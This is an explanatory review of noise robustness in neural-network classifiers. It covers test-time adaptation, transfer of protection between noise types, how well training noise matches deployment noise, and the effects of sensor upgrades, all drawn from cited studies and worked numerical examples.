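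Recent methods concentrate on these difficult cases. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports 59.55% accuracy when the network adapts to one image at a time, more than 10 points above TENT. *MixTTA* (2026) improves four of five existing methods when the classes arrive unevenly, although accuracy still falls for some corruptions. Networks still need protection against collapse, which *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) provides by keeping one representative of every class and restoring the original weights if the network assigns more than a quarter of these representatives to the same class. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) adapts vision transformers and CLIP by adding small modules that are trained in advance and stay fixed during use.

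### Estimating unknown noise from the inputs

If the type of noise is unknown, it may be possible to work it out from the noisy inputs themselves. Jeon, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Time Series Recovery and Classification Using Test-time Noise Simulator Networks*, do this for sensor readings that change over time. Before deployment, they train a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic clean recording. They also train an ordinary classifier on clean recordings. Once noisy recordings arrive, the method works as follows:

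1. A small second network, the noise simulator, starts with a rough guess of how clean recordings become noisy.
2. With the simulator fixed, the method adjusts the code for each recording until the decoder's output, passed through the simulator, resembles the noisy recording.
3. With the codes fixed, it adjusts the simulator to improve the match.
4. After 15 to 25 rounds of these two adjustments, the classifier labels the clean recordings that the decoder produces from the final codes.

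Jeon and colleagues tested this method on PAMAP2, a set of heart-rate and motion recordings of people doing 12 activities. On one person's recordings, the classifier's accuracy was 75.2% when the data was clean and 5.4% when 15% of the readings were missing and the rest had Gaussian noise. The method raised the accuracy on the corrupted data to 59.8%, restoring 78% of the lost accuracy.

In a harder test, each recording had a randomly chosen corruption and was randomly shifted and stretched in time. The method scored 52.6% for the same person. Applying the estimated noise to clean training recordings, then training a denoiser to reverse it, raised the score to 60.4%. A conventional denoiser scored 44.0%, even though the researchers had specified which types of noise could occur. Classifiers trained on some of the noise types averaged only 22.3%. But for another person, a classifier trained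 on all six types of corruption was competitive, so the method's advantage depends on not knowing the noise in advance.

The method needs about 64 noisy recordings to give good results. Jeon and colleagues warn that it can work poorly if the noise is very complicated and has no pattern common to the recordings. Accuracy also varied with the decoder, from 45.6% to 63.1% across three kinds, when the only corruption was a shift and stretch in time.

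*SteeringTTA* (2025) uses a related approach for photographs, but without an explicit model of the noise. It rebuilds the corrupted photograph with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, and uses the classifier's confidence to guide the process. This carries a similar risk to TENT's use of entropy, because if the classifier is confident in the wrong class, the guidance can steer the image towards that class.

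## Does training on one kind of noise protect against another?

Noise training works well when developers know what kind of noise to expect, but often they don't. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it protects against other kinds. In one, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look very similar to people. In another, training on Gaussian noise also raised accuracy on blurred and compressed photographs. Differences in noise strength and training method probably explain much of the conflict.

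### People and networks on twelve distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. For each answer, a person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "car" or "bottle". The short display limited feedback processing in the brain. The networks in the comparison, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, lack such processing and were all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

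The twelve experiments covered uniform noise, blur, the removal of low frequencies, low contrast, rotation, two changes of colour, two changes to the wave patterns that make up an image, and three kinds of irregular warping. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better with low contrast and altered wave patterns, and much better with noise, blur, missing low frequencies, rotation and warping. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks began to favour a few categories. For example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every photograph as a bottle when the uniform noise was strong.

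The human observers practiced for only about ten minutes before each experiment and had probably never seen many of these distortions. Their scores show that a visual system can handle unfamiliar distortions without long training on each one.

### Near-chance transfer between two similar noises

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate ResNet-50 from random weights on each distortion, varying the strength from image to image. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, which showed that the networks could learn to handle the distortions given the right training data.

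Training a network on one distortion rarely protected it against others. It helped slightly with a few, but in other cases it gave lower accuracy than training on ordinary colour photographs. In the most striking failure, networks trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on the other. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but they expected similar human accuracy on both, based on informal comparisons.

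Training on many kinds of distortion didn't protect networks against a noise they had not seen. The researchers trained two more networks on every distortion except one, leaving out uniform noise for the first and salt-and-pepper noise for the second. Both reached high accuracy on all eight conditions they had trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%, so the mismatch lowered accuracy by at least 56 percentage points.

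Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise may have learned a shortcut that fails on uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast to 30% before adding noise, so every intact pixel had a value between 0.35 and 0.65, and every damaged pixel was exactly 0 or 1. A network could learn to ignore the black and white pixels and use the exact values of the rest. That wouldn't work with uniform noise, which changes nearly every pixel. It is harder to explain why training on uniform noise didn't protect against salt-and-pepper noise. At the strongest level of uniform noise, 44% of the pixels went outside the allowed range and became pure black or white, so the network had seen many extreme pixels in training.

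### Gaussian noise that helped with other corruptions

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. At the best noise level, a σ of about 0.5, accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

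The average hides large differences between corruptions:

| Test corruption | Ordinary network | Trained with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

The network did almost as well on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, as on Gaussian noise. That is nearly the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found. Training on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, also raised accuracy on the other two types, to 55% on Gaussian noise and 49% on impulse noise.

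Apart from the noises, the corruptions with the largest accuracy gains were mostly those that alter fine detail. On fog and contrast, which affect broad areas of the image, the network gained no accuracy or lost a little. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that noise training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies.

### Which differences could reconcile the results?

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

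| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Network trained on clean ImageNet |
| Training images | Noise of random strength, on grey images at 30% contrast | Half clean, half with one level of noise, in colour |
| Categories | 16 | 1,000 |
| Test | One intermediate level per distortion | Average over five levels |

Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the noise, which was far greater in the earlier study. Uniform noise between −w and w has a standard deviation (σ) of $w/\sqrt{3}$. The images had 30% of their normal contrast, so relative to the picture, this noise is as strong as noise with a σ of $w/(0.3\sqrt{3})$ at full contrast. The three highest values of w were 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, which correspond to a σ of 0.67, 1.15 and 1.73 before clipping. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of 0.38.

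Such strong noise could also hide some transfer. Every network not trained on uniform noise scored near chance on it, including the one trained on ordinary photographs. If training on another kind of noise had made a network somewhat more robust, its accuracy might still have been close to chance.

The benefit of noise training also depends on the training procedure. Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch and added Gaussian noise to every image, with σ between 0 and 0.4. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 3.9 points higher than without noise training. Rusak and colleagues later gained 7.9 points with the same type of network, but they started from a trained one, kept half the images clean and fixed σ at 0.4. On Gaussian noise itself, the gains were 3.7 points in the first study and 18.8 in the second, so a weak procedure can leave a network poorly protected even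 against the noise it trained on.

These differences make the two results compatible, but it is unclear which difference matters most. Rusak and colleagues did not use their own procedure to repeat the test with uniform and salt-and-pepper noise.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

Transfer also depends on which corruptions are involved. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives an example with motion blur. None of the training sets contained it, but networks trained on shifted and rotated images did much better on it than a network trained on clean images. Training on altered colours didn't help. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur.

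To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues ran images through an ordinary network before and after each transformation t, and averaged the change in the network's last hidden layer. Call this average change f(t). The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption c is then

$$d = \min_{a} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c) \rVert$$

where a runs over 100,000 transformations sampled from the training scheme, and $\bar{f}(c)$ is the average for the corruption. Only the most similar training transformation counts, because a network can learn from rare examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues likewise found that a small share of noisy images gave most of the benefit.

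Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the training transformations' distance from the corruption and the error on that corruption was above 0.6. The correlation was weak for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between photographs.

If the gains come from similarity between the training and test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. The researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that gave an ordinary network about the same error rate on both sets (57.7% on the new corruptions and 58.1% on ImageNet-C). The table shows how much several training methods reduced the error rate on each set.

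| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Noise from a second network that learns to cause errors | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
| AugMix, which blends chains of simple transformations | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images using another network | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

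On the new corruptions, the noise patches lost nearly all of their benefit, while the broader methods kept more than half. These corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, since networks that relied on larger datasets or better designs showed no consistent drop.

Rusak and colleagues' method, in the second row, transferred unevenly. It cut the error rate from 68.6% to 35.8% for a new noise made of scattered dark pixels, but raised it from 49.4% to 56.9% for a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. Other differences in training may have contributed to these changes.

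The measure has flaws. It placed the scattered dark pixels far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept. It also reflects what a network responds to, which may differ from what people see, so two noises that look alike to a person could be far apart on this measure.

### Directions that training leaves unprotected

Rajput gives a mathematical condition for protection in a linear model. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Let v be the weights that ordinary training would choose. A penalty matrix Σ′ sets how strongly training discourages sensitivity in each direction of the input, and λ sets the overall strength. Minimizing $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w - v\rVert^2 + \lambda w^\top\Sigma' w$ gives the weights

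$$w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v$$

If the deployment noise has mean zero and covariance Σ, the average squared change it causes in the output is $w^\top\Sigma w$, called the drift.

Suppose there are two inputs, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the deployment noise affects only input 2, with a variance of 1. The drift is then the square of the second weight. Each penalty below has the same total, either placed on one input or split equally:

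| Penalty | Weights at λ = 1 | Drift at λ = 0 | Drift at λ = 1 | Drift at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On input 2 only | 0.60 and 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Split equally | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| On input 1 only | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A penalty on input 1 never changes the second weight, so the drift stays at 0.64 however large λ becomes. Rajput proves more generally that a strong enough penalty can remove the drift for any original weights only if it covers every direction in which the deployment noise moves the input.

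Equal noise in all directions always meets this condition, so Rajput recommends it as the default when the deployment noise is unknown. However, it also shrinks the weights on useful inputs that the noise does not affect. The equal penalty needs a λ of 2 to reduce the drift to 0.07, and this shrinks the first weight from 0.6 to 0.2. The penalty on input 2 does not change the first weight. Rajput warns that too strong an equal penalty can lower accuracy on clean inputs.

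Drift isn't the same as classification error, however. The equal penalty shrinks both weights here by the same proportion, so the output keeps its sign and a classifier would make exactly the same decisions. The earlier two-feature example, with one precise feature and one noisy feature, shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose deployment adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to feature 1 only, and training noise, where present, has the same strength:

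| Training noise | Weights | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 1 | 69.8% |
| On feature 2 only | 50 and 0.5 | 69.4% |
| On both features | 0.495 and 0.5 | 85.5% |
| On feature 1 only | 0.495 and 1 | 86.8% |

Training with noise on the wrong feature makes the classifier slightly worse, and accuracy falls towards 69.1% as that noise gets stronger. Training with noise on both features gives nearly all of the possible benefit, though accuracy is 1.3 points lower than with noise on the right feature alone.

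Rajput's proof does not extend to deep networks in general, and an experiment with pictures of clothing suggests why that matters. The test noise was confined to 16 directions in the space of all possible images. Rajput first forced networks to ignore chosen directions completely, then tried an ordinary training penalty instead:

| Method | No protection | Wrong directions | All directions equally | Right directions |
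|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to ignore the directions | 39.9% | 44.1% | 65.5% | 75.8% |
| Trained with a penalty | 44.0% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

The results in the first row follow the linear model's pattern. In the second row, penalizing the wrong directions worked as well as penalizing all of them, and the differences between the three penalties were within run-to-run variation. Rajput notes that the fixed error may not appear at the moderate penalties used in practice.

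Coverage also can't explain why protection doesn't transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, since both disturb each pixel independently and so cover every direction. It doesn't explain why training with independent noise in each pixel made the microscope network of Terbe and colleagues less accurate on real noisy images, either. In deep networks, then, the shape of the noise matters as well as its directions.

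### Transfer in studies from 2025 and 2026

In recent experiments, training on one kind of noise has mostly given limited protection against another and done little harm. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) further trained a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made little or no difference on noisy images, and training on noise made little or no difference on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

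Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on defocus blur by 8 points. They trained for much longer than Gao and colleagues, with 30 to 90 passes through ImageNet's million or so photographs, compared with at most ten passes through 10,000. Gao and colleagues also tested on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small gain.

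Protection against one kind of noise seems to transfer more easily to other kinds of noise than to other corruptions. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with noise added to their internal activity, patterned on how a network responds to one corruption. Some of the protection carried over between corruptions that add noise or change brightness, and Gaussian and impulse noise were the most compatible pair.

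A network's design can reduce how much accuracy it loses when the noise changes. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) compares three systems that recognize emotions from sound and video. All three were trained on inputs with parts masked out and tested on inputs with Gaussian noise, and all lost accuracy. The system that lost the least separates an input's content from its damage and gives more weight to whichever of sound or video seems more reliable.

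In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) trained networks to attend to the same regions of a corrupted image as of the clean original, with each network trained on one type of corruption. This rarely made a network less robust to the other types. On CIFAR-10-C, the method reduced the mean corruption error from 94.2% to 30.4%. But that figure combines 15 networks, each tested on the corruption it had trained on, so a user would have to know which corruption to expect to choose a network.

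## Should training noise match deployment noise?

Developers who know what type of noise to expect still have to choose how much of it to train on. The natural choice is the deployment level, and no other level gives better results with unlimited examples and computing time. With limited examples, some learners do better when the training data is noisier than the deployment data, and others do better when it is cleaner.

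### A grid of training and test levels

Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied training and test noise separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using noise that replaces a share p of the pixels with random greys. They trained 20 networks with three hidden layers at each of 21 noise levels, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.05. They tested every network at 81 noise levels, which gives about 34,000 accuracy scores. Each network made 20 passes through the training data, with new noise added to the images on each pass.

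The best training noise level was close to the test noise level. Every network was most accurate on clean digits, and accuracy fell steadily as test noise increased.

The earlier two-feature example, with one precise feature and one noisy feature, reproduces both patterns exactly. The table gives the accuracy when training and deployment add Gaussian noise with the standard deviations shown:

| Training noise | No test noise | Test noise 0.3 | Test noise 1 | Test noise 3 | Average |
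|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.0% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 80.4% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 91.5% | 80.6% | 63.5% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 89.9% | 88.6% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 80.6% |

Accuracy falls along every row, and it is highest in each column where the training and test noise match. Matched training must give the highest accuracy in each column because here it produces the best possible rule for that test noise, so A(q, q) ≥ A(p, q) for any training condition p and test condition q. This assumes that training finds the best rule for its own data, and the exceptions occur when it doesn't.

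A wrong guess about the noise level can reduce accuracy a little or a lot. When the test noise is 1, training at 3 lowers accuracy by less than 1 point, but training without noise lowers it by 10.9 points.

### When the deployment level is unknown

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also looked for the best single training level when the test level could be anything from 0 to 1. They averaged each network's accuracy over the whole range:

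$$\bar{A}(p_\text{train}) = \int_0^1 A(p_\text{train}, p_\text{test})\, dp_\text{test}$$

This average peaked at a training level of about 0.65, and they suggest that level for cases where the test noise is unknown.

The figure assumes that every test level is equally likely, so half of the test images have more than half of their pixels replaced. Only a very bad camera would produce that much noise. If most images in use were nearly clean, a lower training level would do better. The peak is probably above 0.5 because the networks' accuracies differ most at the middle and upper test levels. Most networks do well at levels near 0, and all of them are guessing at levels near 1.

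The figure also depends on the dataset. Heavy training noise does unusually little harm with digits, because comparing a digit with the average of each class is often enough to identify it. An average of photographs of dogs in different poses is much less informative, so heavy training noise would probably reduce accuracy more and the best level would be lower.

In the two-feature table, training at a noise level of 0.3 gives the best average accuracy when all four test levels are equally common. If the two noisier levels are four times as common as the other two, training at 1 is best, with an average of 76.1% against 73.0% for training at 0.3. Training at 1 is also best if all four levels are equally common but a mistake at either of the two noisier levels does four times as much harm, because the levels then get the same weights. Mistakes on noisier images might do more harm in a driver-assistance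 camera, for example, if its images are noisiest at night, when a pedestrian it misses is also hardest for the driver to spot.

Training can also use a mixture of noise levels. *MIST* (2019) describes a training method for networks that correct errors in radio messages. Earlier methods fixed the noise level in advance, but this one picks a new level at random from a chosen range for every training message. If the noise level varies in deployment, a mixture matches it better than any single level does, so training on a mixture could give higher accuracy than training at the best single level. The network may also learn to estimate how noisy each input is and adjust. For example, the background of a handwritten digit should be black, so the share of grey pixels there shows how many pixels the noise has replaced.

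*An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (2017), a paper about radio systems, warns that a wide range of noise levels can make training much slower, and that training only on very noisy signals can hide structure the network needs when the signal is clearer. One way to avoid both problems is to start with little noise and add more during training. Other researchers had found that this improved their results significantly.

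### Two experiments with mismatched noise

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) changed the type of noise between training and testing but kept its standard deviation at 0.5. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers label many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer, a technique that can guarantee resistance to small attacks. Every network was most accurate with the type of noise it had trained on, although the researchers had thought that a network might do better with test noise that was easier to remove than its training noise.

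A study of radio transmitters seems to point the other way. Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019), in *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell 100 aircraft transmitters apart by tiny imperfections in their hardware. They sorted real recordings by signal-to-noise ratio and trained and tested on different groups:

| Test recordings | Trained above 5 dB (least noisy) | Trained at 2 to 5 dB | Trained below 2 dB (noisiest) |
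|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 dB | not reported | 81.7% | 73.5% |
| 2 to 5 dB | 68.9% | not reported | 71.1% |
| Below 2 dB | 32.3% | 51.3% | not reported |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude that networks do better when the training data are noisier than the test data. The table gives only weak support for this, because it leaves out all three cells where training and test noise match. In the top and bottom rows, the training group closer to the test group did better, as we would expect if matching helps. Only the middle row compares training data noisier than the test data with training data cleaner than the test data, and networks trained on the noisier data scored 2.3 points higher.

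The researchers then added artificial noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, to the training recordings for the network in the bottom left cell, which had the largest mismatch. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 43.3%. This still looks like a gain from better matching, because a training recording that started at 5 decibels would end up between 3 and 4 and so remain cleaner than the test recordings.

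Other results from this experiment are harder to explain. Weaker training noise, at 20 decibels, lowered accuracy to 15.3%. Accuracy rose to 45.4% when the researchers also added noise at 100 decibels to the test recordings. Noise at 100 decibels has a ten-billionth of the signal's energy, too little to hide anything in a radio recording. The network may have reacted to another effect of the added noise, such as the loss of exactly repeated values in the digital files. If so, these gains are weak evidence about which noise level is best.

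### Why decoders can learn more from noisier data

The best evidence for deliberately noisier training comes from decoders, which recover messages sent over a noisy channel. In *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018), the sender transmits two values for each message bit, each +1 or −1. The channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where σ = 1 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels. A neural network then classifies each message bit as 0 or 1.

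The paper recommends matching the noise only up to a point:

$$\text{SNR}_\text{train} = \min\{\text{SNR}_\text{test},\ 10\log_{10}(2^{2r}-1)\}$$

Here r is the code rate, the number of message bits divided by the number of transmitted values. At a rate of 1/2, the threshold is 0 decibels. A decoder meant for a noisier channel than that should be trained at the channel's own noise level. A decoder meant for a cleaner channel should still be trained at 0 decibels, with more noise than the channel has.

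Matched data from a clean channel contain very few difficult examples. The network in the paper trained on 12,000 messages of 100 bits, or 1.2 million bits. If the channel is so clean that a good decoder gets one bit in a million wrong, the whole training set contains only about one bit hard enough to cause such an error. Nearly all the rest are easy, and the network learns little from them. At 0 decibels, many more examples lie near the boundary between two answers.

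The threshold comes from information theory. The highest rate at which a Gaussian channel can carry messages reliably is $r = \frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + S)$, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio (not in decibels). Solving for S gives $2^{2r} - 1$, the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which reliable decoding at rate r is possible. *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* uses this value as a crude estimate of where the difficult examples lie. In its experiments with codes of six rates, the best signal-to-noise ratio for training followed the test ratio up to roughly the predicted threshold and then stayed constant.

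Too much noise is also harmful. *Active Deep Decoding of Linear Codes* (2019) discusses an earlier experiment that trained separate decoders at whole-number levels from −4 to 8 decibels. Training failed when almost all the messages were error-free, and also when almost all were very noisy.

This mismatch does little harm because the best decoding rule barely depends on the noise level. To recover a whole message from Gaussian noise, it is best to choose the valid message whose transmitted values are closest to the received ones, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. A network trained with more noise therefore learns the same rule from more useful examples. In the two-feature example, by contrast, noise changes how much weight each feature should get.

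### Why cleaner data can also win

If the best rule is the same at every noise level, cleaner training data can also have an advantage. Consider again the classifier that Turgeman and Tirer studied, which estimates the average of each of two classes and assigns an input to the nearer one. The noise is equally strong in all d measurements, so this is the right rule at any level. Let N be the number of training examples per class, √S half the distance between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of the deployment noise, and ρ the standard deviation of the training noise divided by that of the deployment noise. The accuracy is then approximately

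$$A \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2\,\frac{d}{2NS}}}\right)$$

With √S = 1.5 and 2,000 measurements, the results are:

| Training noise relative to deployment noise | 500 examples per class | 50,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| Equal | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Double | 75.9% | 93.0% |

With 500 examples, training with half the deployment noise raises accuracy by 5 points over matched training, because the estimated averages are more precise. With 50,000 examples, the estimates are good at every noise level and the advantage almost disappears.

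Noise thus helps the decoders and hurts this classifier because they learn differently. A decoder trained by reducing its errors learns little from an example it already classifies correctly and confidently. A classifier that averages its examples learns from all of them, so noise only makes the averages less exact.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found a benefit from noise-free training in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They compare it to practising tennis indoors before a windy match. Using 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, they trained one program in the noisy game and another in the normal game, then tested both in the noisy game. The noise gave every move a small chance of an unexpected outcome, such as a game piece landing somewhere it could not normally reach. They averaged the results of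 500 programs for each setting.

In several variants, the program trained without noise scored higher than the one trained with it, and the gap remained after 1,000 training games. In other variants, training in the noisy game was better. Noise-free training tended to match or beat noisy training when both programs had explored mostly the same situations and moves, and tended to do worse when the noisy game led to situations that the normal game rarely produced. The correlation between this overlap in exploration and the difference in scores was moderate for Pac-Man (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.43) and weak for Pong (0.26).

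These programs received the exact state of the game, and the noise affected only what happened next, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a classifier with a noisy sensor. Most of the programs also stored their estimates in tables instead of using neural networks. Bono and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the effect extends to deep networks and real environments. Still, the likely cause resembles the one in the averaging example. Clean experience can give more precise estimates from the same number of trials, if it covers the situations that matter.

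### Does mismatch help only weak learners?

Matching the training and test distributions is not always best, even without input noise. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) showed this for supervised learning, regardless of the target function, in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*.

Suppose a learner has to predict heights along a straight line at positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every measured height has some random error. If the training positions are also spread evenly, the average squared error of the fitted line is 2τ²/N, where τ² is the variance of the measurement error and N is the number of measurements. If half are at −1 and half at 1, the error falls to 1.33τ²/N, because points far apart determine the slope more precisely. The gain is the same for any line, but training only at the two ends would fail badly if the true relationship were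 a curve.

González (2015), in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its "dual distribution". Developers with a fixed dataset can imitate it by weighting some examples more than others. However, uneven weights make the dataset behave like a smaller one, and this loss can outweigh the benefit.

A similar effect applies to the share of noisy images in a training set. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) shows that test performance can improve when the training proportions differ from the test proportions, even if training on one kind of example doesn't help with another. Suppose 90% of a camera's images are clean and 10% are noisy, and the error rate on each kind is 100 divided by its number of training examples. With 10,000 training images in the same proportions, the error rates are 1.1% on clean images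 and 10% on noisy ones, an average of 2.0% across the camera's images. With 7,500 clean and 2,500 noisy images, they are 1.3% and 4%, an average of 1.6%. Adding 1,500 noisy images helps more than removing 1,500 clean ones hurts, because the original training set had so few noisy images.

Matching is not always best, even with a learner that makes better use of the matched data than those in these examples. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows this for the best efficient learning algorithm for each training distribution, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size. The result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.

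One of the proofs works roughly like this:

1. A secret key of n bits determines the label, 0 or 1, of every possible input of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the labels quickly, but without it they look random to any efficient learner.
2. For n special inputs, the label is changed to reveal one bit of the key.
3. In the test, all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely. If n is 100, the chance that a given input is special is less than 1 in $10^{28}$.
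4. A learner trained on matched data will almost certainly never see a special input, so it does little better than guessing.
5. A learner trained only on the special inputs can read off the key and then label any input correctly.

The mismatch therefore raises accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%, which no efficient learner could achieve from matched data. This result depends on limited computing time, because with unlimited time a learner could find a good rule from a reasonable number of matched examples, for instance by checking every possible key. Pérez-Guijarro points out that the construction depends on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The proof shows that matched training data isn't always best, but it doesn't involve noisy inputs, so it gives no reason to expect a large gain from mismatched sensor noise.

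### Collecting clean data and adding noise

The data collected need not have the same noise as the data shown to the network. Clean examples are at least as useful to collect as the same number of noisy ones, even for a network that will only see noisy inputs. Someone who knows the deployment noise can make any number of noisy examples from clean ones, at any noise level, but can't turn noisy examples back into clean ones. Tahmassebpur and colleagues, for example, added new noise to each digit on every training pass, which makes the network less likely to mistake a particular pattern of noise for part of the digit.

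The advantage disappears if the artificial noise does not resemble the real noise, as happened when Terbe and colleagues trained their microscope network with independent noise in each pixel. A modest number of real noisy examples may then be more useful than a large clean dataset with unrealistic noise added.

For most classifiers, the deployment noise level is a sensible starting point for training, but a higher or lower level can produce a better network and is worth trying, especially when examples are scarce or errors are rare. The labelled examples used to compare those levels should still have the same noise as the deployment data, because testing on different noise measures accuracy under the wrong conditions.

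## What happens when the sensor improves after training?

If a factory trains a network on readings from a noisy sensor and later installs a better sensor without retraining, the network's accuracy changes from A(noisy, noisy) to A(noisy, clean). Networks trained on images with added random noise are usually more accurate on clean images than on noisy ones. The effect of replacing a real device is harder to predict, because a new scanner or camera may also change the contrast, sharpness and processing of the images. One hospital referral system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients scanned on its original device and 46.6% of those scanned on another.

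### Upgrade gain and retraining gain

The factory's owner may want to know whether the old network will do better with the new sensor than it did with the old one, and whether a retrained network would do better still. Each question compares two cells of the table:

$$\text{upgrade gain} = A(\text{noisy, clean}) - A(\text{noisy, noisy})$$

$$\text{retraining gain} = A(\text{clean, clean}) - A(\text{noisy, clean})$$

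The two gains add up to the information loss, A(clean, clean) minus A(noisy, noisy). A better sensor restores the information that the noise had hidden, and the upgrade gain is the accuracy that the old network gains from it. In the two-feature example, accuracy rises from 80.6% to 93.2% without retraining, so the upgrade gain is 12.6 of the 19.4 points.

For a linear classifier, removing zero-mean Gaussian noise narrows the spread of each class's scores without changing their average. Accuracy on a class therefore rises if its average score is on the correct side of the decision boundary and falls if it is on the wrong side. In the two-feature example, both averages are on the correct side, so removing the noise improves accuracy on both classes.

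With unlimited examples, matched training is best, so the retraining gain can't be negative. With few examples from the new sensor, the old network can be more accurate than a retrained one. For example, Turgeman and Tirer's averaging classifier, with the same settings as before, scores 93.0% on the new sensor after learning from 50,000 examples per class on a sensor with twice the noise. Retraining it on only 500 new examples per class lowers its accuracy to 86.2%. One new example is as useful as four old ones here, so the owner would need 12,500 new examples per class to match the old network. This calculation assumes that the best rule is the same for both sensors.

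### Clean images after very noisy training

Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on images with far more noise than most real sensors produce, then tested them on clean images. They used MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. They averaged the results over 100 noisy versions of the training set at each noise level.

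People find the training images extremely hard to recognise when random greys replace 75% of the pixels. Networks trained on them still scored roughly 80% to 90% on clean digits and 70% to 80% on clean images from the other two datasets. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three datasets. It fell to the level of guessing only when nearly every training pixel was random.

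Every network in the digit experiments did better on clean digits than on noisy ones, so the upgrade gain was always positive. Small networks trained on clean digits typically score about 98%, so the retraining gain after an upgrade from 75% noise would be roughly 8 to 18 points.

Cleaner tests also helped the networks that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained on their noisiest radio recordings, but only by 2.4 points.

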